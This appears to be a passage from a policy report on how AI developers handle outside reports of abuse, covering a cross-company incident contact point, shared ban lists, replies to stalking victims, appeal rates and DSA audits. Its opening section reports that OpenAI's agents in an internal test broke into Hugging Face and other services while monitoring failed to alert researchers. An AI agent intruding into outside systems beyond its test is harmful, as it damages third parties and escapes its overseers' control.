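| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

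From 17 to 20 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, the victim, only as a worried customer and not as the company responsible. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and Hugging Face had records of what someone had done to its systems, but nobody had yet connected the two.

Hugging Face needed a single contact point that could reach the security teams of all the large developers at once. An ordinary reporting address at OpenAI would not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face would have had to know to write there. Hugging Face's message could have given the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses and accounts involved, and asked every developer to search its systems. Each developer would have had to reply within 24 hours, even if it found nothing.

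If Hugging Face had sent such a message on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the answer on the 17th instead of the 20th. This best case assumes that Hugging Face had details OpenAI could search for. But OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement within about a day of its own alert, so a search was feasible once somebody had a reason to look.

If notified three days earlier, Hugging Face would have known sooner who had been in its systems and whom to ask for the full records. Several other services that the agents had broken into could also have started checking for damage earlier. The attack had already peaked, so earlier notice would not have prevented it. The larger delay came before 16 July, because OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

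The Frontier Model Forum could run this kind of contact point for its members, but Hugging Face isn't one of its six members. The Forum plans to begin its trial with other frontier developers, which may not include a company that mainly hosts other people's models. A contact point for victims has to accept reports from companies that don't belong to any industry group. A sector centre or a government cybersecurity agency may therefore be a better host, with the developers supplying contact names and phone numbers that are staffed at night.

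The people who answer reports also need to be able to search research systems, not only customer accounts. Otherwise, they will miss an internal test and truthfully report that no customer was involved. They should not need permission from the team that ran the test, because that team might have made the mistake under investigation.

A simpler habit that would also have helped is for a developer contacting a company that has just announced a break-in to ask "Could any of this have come from us?" as well as "Is our data safe?" The answer will usually be no, and the search takes a few hours. An attacker could pose as a victim to learn how a developer's systems work, so staff should verify who is asking and keep the first reply short.

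### When one wrongful ban becomes many

The strongest reason for caution about sharing is that it can spread mistakes. Suppose a developer shares a list of 1,000 people it has banned for fraud, and 50 of them are innocent. If those 50 also have accounts with five other companies, and all five ban everyone on the list, that adds 250 wrongful bans. Each innocent person has to appeal to six companies, five of which know only that a competitor banned that person.

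Copied bans can also look like independent evidence, just as 300 reports of the same rumour can. If a second company bans a man because he is on the list, the first may take that as confirmation that its own ban was right.

Developers reverse a substantial number of bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. Anthropic says almost 11% of appeals led to a reversal in the following half-year. Most of these bans would never have appeared on a shared list, and the figures don't show why Anthropic changed its mind. But if it had sent every ban to its competitors immediately, it would have had to send them about 42,000 corrections in six months.

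Jane Doe's case shows how quickly a correction may be needed. OpenAI closed her former partner's account under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons" and reversed the decision the next day. If OpenAI had shared the label with other companies within minutes, they might still have had him listed under it weeks later.

Some lists would name the victims of a crime. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One ran attacks for a month with other people's keys, so the activity seemed to come from the keys' owners. A developer that shared the account holder's name too early would have accused someone whose key had been stolen.

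Governments can also exploit shared lists. OpenAI banned a user connected with Chinese law enforcement whose reports described a campaign against Hui Bo, a government critic who posts on X. According to those reports, operatives posted abusive replies to him, provoked him into arguing back, and filed thousands of complaints about what he said. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but in November 2025 X was restricting his account. If X had automatically passed the restriction to other companies, the same operation could have led them to restrict him too.

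Companies that share bans should assume that some complainants will try to get false accusations onto their shared list. Anthropic found that a China-based user was planning mass complaints against Uyghur journalists, and that an Iranian unit had used Claude to build a tool for mass reporting on Telegram.

The best safeguard is to share evidence rather than conclusions. A developer can tell another company that an email address sent 400 scam messages between certain dates, and attach a few examples. The recipient then checks its own records and decides whether to act under its own rules. Lantern already works this way. The Tech Coalition tells participants that a signal is not proof of abuse and that they must review it before acting.

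If the five companies in the example review every name and clear 80% of the innocent people, the number of additional wrongful bans falls from 250 to 50. But reviews also clear some guilty people, because the harmful part of their activity happened elsewhere. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing an attack drone, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A second developer that received nine similar names might find nothing wrong with most of them. It could watch those accounts more closely for a few months without closing them.

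The amount of review needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a company blocks the wrong internet address for an hour, a few customers may have trouble logging in, so software can block reported addresses without human review as long as the blocks expire. A ban on a named person needs a human decision, because many people may share an address, and one reseller in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

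Every shared entry should show who first made the claim, how sure they were and whether they saw the evidence themselves, so that companies don't mistake copies of one claim for independent confirmation. The sender should record who received the entry so that it can send all of them any correction, and the entry should expire unless somebody renews it with new evidence. A person who loses an account partly because of outside information needs to know that, or he can't challenge the information. A criminal investigation may justify a delay in telling him, but not hiding it forever.

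None of the three arrangements would help the woman with the forty emails. If OpenAI closed her former partner's account, he could open one with Anthropic or Google that afternoon, and neither would have any reason to investigate him. A shared blacklist of alleged stalkers would be a poor solution, because stalkers could use it to get their victims banned by every company that used it.

Developers could instead let her send the same report to several companies at once. OpenAI's form could include a box she can tick to forward her report to other developers, listed by name. She then wouldn't have to find each company's form or guess which chatbot he will use next. Each company would treat the report as a new external report and investigate before doing anything to his account. But more companies would hold painful details about her life, so the box should be unticked by default.

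## What should the people involved be told, and who checks the system?

When a developer closes a stalker's account, the woman who reported him needs to know whether he can still use the tool, and he needs to know which rule he broke and how to appeal. Neither can see how the company decided, so someone else has to check that it handles such cases properly.

### What a useful reply contains

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) contains only loose promises to reporters. The company aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and tells people the result "as appropriate". The woman with the forty emails would get much more from a message like this invented one:

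> We are writing about case 4182. On 3 March, a member of our safety team read your report and the four emails you attached, and reviewed the account linked to the address you gave. The account broke our rules on harassment and we have closed it. He may open another or use a different service. If you hear from him again, you can reply to this message. If you think we missed something, you can reply "review" within six months and a different person will look at the case.

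The sentence about what staff reviewed is easy to leave out, but it lets her correct them. If the worst threat was in a fifth email that they didn't review, she can send it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got only one reply in its test of OpenAI, and that reply didn't identify the report it was answering.

If the company does nothing, she needs to know why, because her next step depends on the reason. If staff couldn't find an account, she can look for other addresses the man uses. If they found one but saw only harmless chats, she may need more evidence, or he may be using another company's chatbot.

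A stalker could send a report just to get information, so the developer should check who the reporter is before confirming that an account exists. It can ask her to forward one of the original emails. If the email's text matches a draft in the reported user's chats, the reporter very probably received it, or at least has access to the inbox it was sent to. Until the developer has checked, staff can give her a case number, ask for more details and say nothing about any account.

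### What privacy law may forbid

A named man's personal information includes whether he has an account and whether he lost it for harassing someone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company share such information if it has a lawful reason, which can include another person's interests when they outweigh his. The rules are stricter for information about health or criminal offences. A developer therefore has a good case for telling a threatened woman that it closed his account, but a poor one for telling her that he asked about his medication. If her report counts as a notice under the Digital Services Act, the company has to tell her its decision anyway.

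If the US Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, it generally lets a company give private individuals records other than what a user wrote, such as whether an account is open. A developer that refuses to tell a verified victim anything "for privacy reasons" is probably being more cautious than either law requires.

Deciding whether to share the contents of the chats is harder. Jane Doe's lawyers said OpenAI agreed to suspend her former partner's account but refused their other requests, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. They also accused the company of withholding information about plans to harm her. A victim can ask a court for the chats, as Doe did, but she should get any urgent warning without having to sue.

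### Does feedback make people report again?

People who hear nothing back probably stop reporting, but research that tests this directly is hard to find. Doe apparently sent no second notice after OpenAI stopped replying, but she may have had other reasons, such as going to the police instead.

A developer could cheaply test whether explaining outcomes makes people more likely to report again. It could randomly send half of the users who report a bad answer a short explanation of the outcome, send the other half only a receipt, and count who reports again within six months. It should also check whether the later reports are more accurate, since an explanation may teach people what the company can act on. It shouldn't run the experiment on people who report threats, because half of them would go without information they may need to stay safe.

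### The reported user's side

OpenAI says it "may" give users details and reasons when it takes action against them. Users can appeal by email or through support, and the company "may" reassess the case. OpenAI promises to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds. Where it applies, the Digital Services Act requires companies to give users a statement of reasons that includes the facts, the rule or law they broke, whether software was involved in the decision, and how to challenge it.

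Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a more open policy, under which Tumblr's owner notifies users of complaints against them unless the law forbids it. This works well for copyright, since the user may have a licence that the person complaining didn't know about. It would work badly for stalking, because the stalker could delete his chats or confront his victim before the developer acts.

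The developer should therefore notify him when it acts and explain why, citing his own chats. It could tell him that on two dates he asked for messages intended to frighten a particular person. He can then respond, perhaps by explaining that he was writing a novel, without seeing her report.

European law makes it harder to protect her, because the statement of reasons sent to the man must say, where relevant, whether the decision followed an outside notice, and he could guess who sent it. Where this rule applies, the developer should tell her in advance when he will get the statement, so she can arrange to be somewhere else.

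Staff also shouldn't help banned users get back in. According to Futurism, OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people to open new accounts after a deactivation. That advice lets people get around correct bans, and it does little for someone banned by mistake, because the false accusation stays on their record.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

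| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have banned people more carelessly, reviewed appeals more generously, or corrected one faulty classifier that had flagged thousands of innocent users.

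The figures also can't show how many bans were wrong, because the owners of about 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026 if all the unappealed bans were right, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff review a random sample of 1,000 unappealed bans.

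None of the other five developers compared earlier appears to publish all three numbers for its chatbot. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans or appeals, but the company's EU spreadsheets include complaints about moderation decisions.

Tumblr goes further by separating appeals by users who lost content or accounts from appeals by people whose reports it rejected. In the second half of 2025, it approved 42% of appeals by users (3,488), according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. Tumblr also publishes its median response time for reporters' appeals. An AI developer that counts only banned users' appeals will learn about wrongful bans but not about reports it wrongly dismissed.

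In the EU, users of online platforms can also take a dispute to an outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, had made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). That rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong, because the centre rules for the user by default when a platform fails to send the disputed content. The centre complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that this happens in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. An outside body that reviewed chatbot bans would have the same problem unless somebody handed over private conversations. The banned user could agree to that, but his chats may also contain his victim's address.

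### Should the reporter be heard before an account is restored?

When a banned user appeals, the reviewer usually hears only from him. If the ban began with a report, the reporter may know something that would change the decision, such as that the user had sent her another threat the night before he appealed.

But giving the reporter a veto over restoring the account would be unfair. A malicious reporter could keep an innocent person locked out forever by objecting every time. Even an honest one may be too frightened to agree to anyone getting their account back.

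A reasonable compromise is to ask her only whether anything has happened since she wrote, and give her two days to answer. Only new facts that staff can check should delay the decision further. If the company banned the wrong person because two men share a name, it should restore the account at once and tell her about the mistake. Whenever the company restores a reported user's account, it should tell her before he can log in.

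This wouldn't take much work. If one in 100 of Anthropic's 42,000 reversals had involved a report about a particular person, its staff would have had to write to about 16 reporters a week.

The rule wouldn't have helped Doe in August 2025, because she hadn't yet reported her former partner when OpenAI restored his account.

### What auditors found at the large platforms

Very large online platforms and search engines in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of these audits, of 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG is an accounting firm that sells advice on complying with the Act, so it has some interest in finding compliance difficult.

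The worst results were for the duty to tell reporters promptly what the service decided and how to challenge it. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the audit reports, up from 15% a year earlier, and a fully positive one in only 19%. Platforms did better at deciding on the notices, where negative opinions fell from 36% to 14%. It is odd that so many companies fail at notifying reporters, which is the easier task because software can do it once someone has made the decision.

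A negative opinion means that the auditor found a serious failure to comply. It doesn't mean that 43% of reporters heard nothing.

The auditors examined the reporting forms, the messages that followed and the procedures behind them. Many forms were hard to use without an account. Confirmations of receipt arrived late or never, and many statements of reasons left out the legal basis or the options for appeal. Only 5% of audit opinions on the duty to tell the police about suspected threats to life were negative, but the auditors found significant delays in passing cases on, too few keywords for detecting threats, and slow sorting by hand.

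How auditors test compliance with a duty affects what they can find. In a control-based test, they check whether the company has a procedure and follows it. In a substantive test, they take actual cases and check what happened. KPMG found that auditors mixed the two and did not always explain which they had used. A company could pass a control-based test by having and following a written rule for urgent reports, even if the rule sends the wrong reports to the urgent queue.

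The opinions are also hard to compare. Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article. X received no negative opinion on any single duty, though its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. Yet in an earlier test by Li and colleagues, X ignored all 25 reports made under its own rule on nudity, which an audit of legal notices might not cover.

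OpenAI will have to respond to the recommendations of auditors who examine ChatGPT's search service, according to Search Engine Journal. Services that the Commission designated in 2024 published their first audits in late 2025, so the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT's search until 2028.

### Five figures every developer should publish

The EU template already breaks down notices, actions, complaints and response times by category, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. A worldwide minimum standard for external reports could have five parts.

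| Figure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Reports by type | Threats to a person, harmful answers, flaws and other reports, with the number for which staff couldn't find the account |
| Time to first human review | The median and the 90th percentile for each type, including reports that nobody has read yet |
| Action rate | The share of each type that led to a warning, limit, ban, referral or change to the model |
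| Reversals | Accounts restored after an appeal, and rejected reports that succeeded after the reporter complained |
| Later serious harm | Reports followed within a year by a death, a serious injury or an arrest for violence involving the reported user |

The 90th percentile is the time within which staff first looked at 90% of the reports. It matters because the median doesn't show how long the slowest half waited.

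| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first human review | 12 reports after 1 hour, 5 after 8 hours, 3 after 30 days | All 20 after 6 hours |
| Median | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| 90th percentile | 30 days | 6 hours |

Developer A looks six times as fast by the median, but three of the people who reported threats to it waited a month. If A combined its 20 threat reports with 980 complaints about rude answers that it opened within an hour, the median and the 90th percentile for all 1,000 reports would both be an hour or less, and neither would show those three waits. Developers therefore need to publish the times for threats separately.

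The last figure is the hardest to collect because a developer may never learn that a reported user hurt someone unless the case reaches the news or the courts. It could ask people who filed reports whether they are safe three months later, though some victims won't want another message. A company that asks will find more harm than one that doesn't, so it should also publish how it looked for harm. In some countries the numbers would be small enough to identify people, which is a reason to publish only a worldwide total. Harm after a report doesn't prove that the developer could have prevented it, but each case should still lead to an internal review of what staff knew and when.

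### Three ways to check a developer

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own statistics | Every report it recorded, all year and in every country | Reports it lost or misclassified, and anything it chooses not to count |
| Independent audit | What staff did with particular reports, and whether the statistics match the files | Duties outside the audit's scope, and problems that arise after it ends |
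| Planted test reports | What a reporter actually experiences, and whether the developer believes false reports | What happened inside the company, and rare failures |

Audits are a useful check on the statistics. KPMG reports that some auditors found mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published transparency reports. But an auditor who samples the company's files can't find a report that never reached those files, such as one that a spam filter deleted. Planting a test report can reveal this kind of loss, because the sender knows the report should be there.

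Planted reports have other limits. If a developer handles all 100 reports in a test correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Fake emergencies take reviewers away from real ones, so testers can't send many. And as in CCDH's test, an outsider can't tell why a company didn't reply.

An auditor could avoid most of these problems by submitting test reports itself. It would arrange the test with one senior person at the developer, send a few dozen true and false reports through the public form over several months, and follow each one through the company's files. The senior person could stop staff from calling the police about an invented stalker. The reviewers wouldn't know which reports were tests, so they couldn't treat them any better than the rest.

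### OpenAI's promised safety report

OpenAI's Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and every six months after that. It will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, and how well its safeguards work.

OpenAI has not committed to any of the five figures, and its announcement lets the company decide which findings are "meaningful", according to Rijo. The promised examples might include a report that came before serious harm, but a company that chooses its own examples can leave out its worst failures. The announcement does not indicate that OpenAI's report will cover external reports at all, or separate them from internal detection.

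Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that, under the announced changes, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Some of these users will be writing novels or describing violence they suffered. Someone should also count and report how many accounts OpenAI pauses, how many users appeal, and how many users it misjudged.

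OpenAI could include most of the five figures in its first edition without much extra work. It could calculate the 90th percentile from the response times it already collects for the EU. It would also need to record when a person first opened each report, separately from when the company acted. It couldn't yet include the figure for later harm, because a year won't have passed since the reports arrived.
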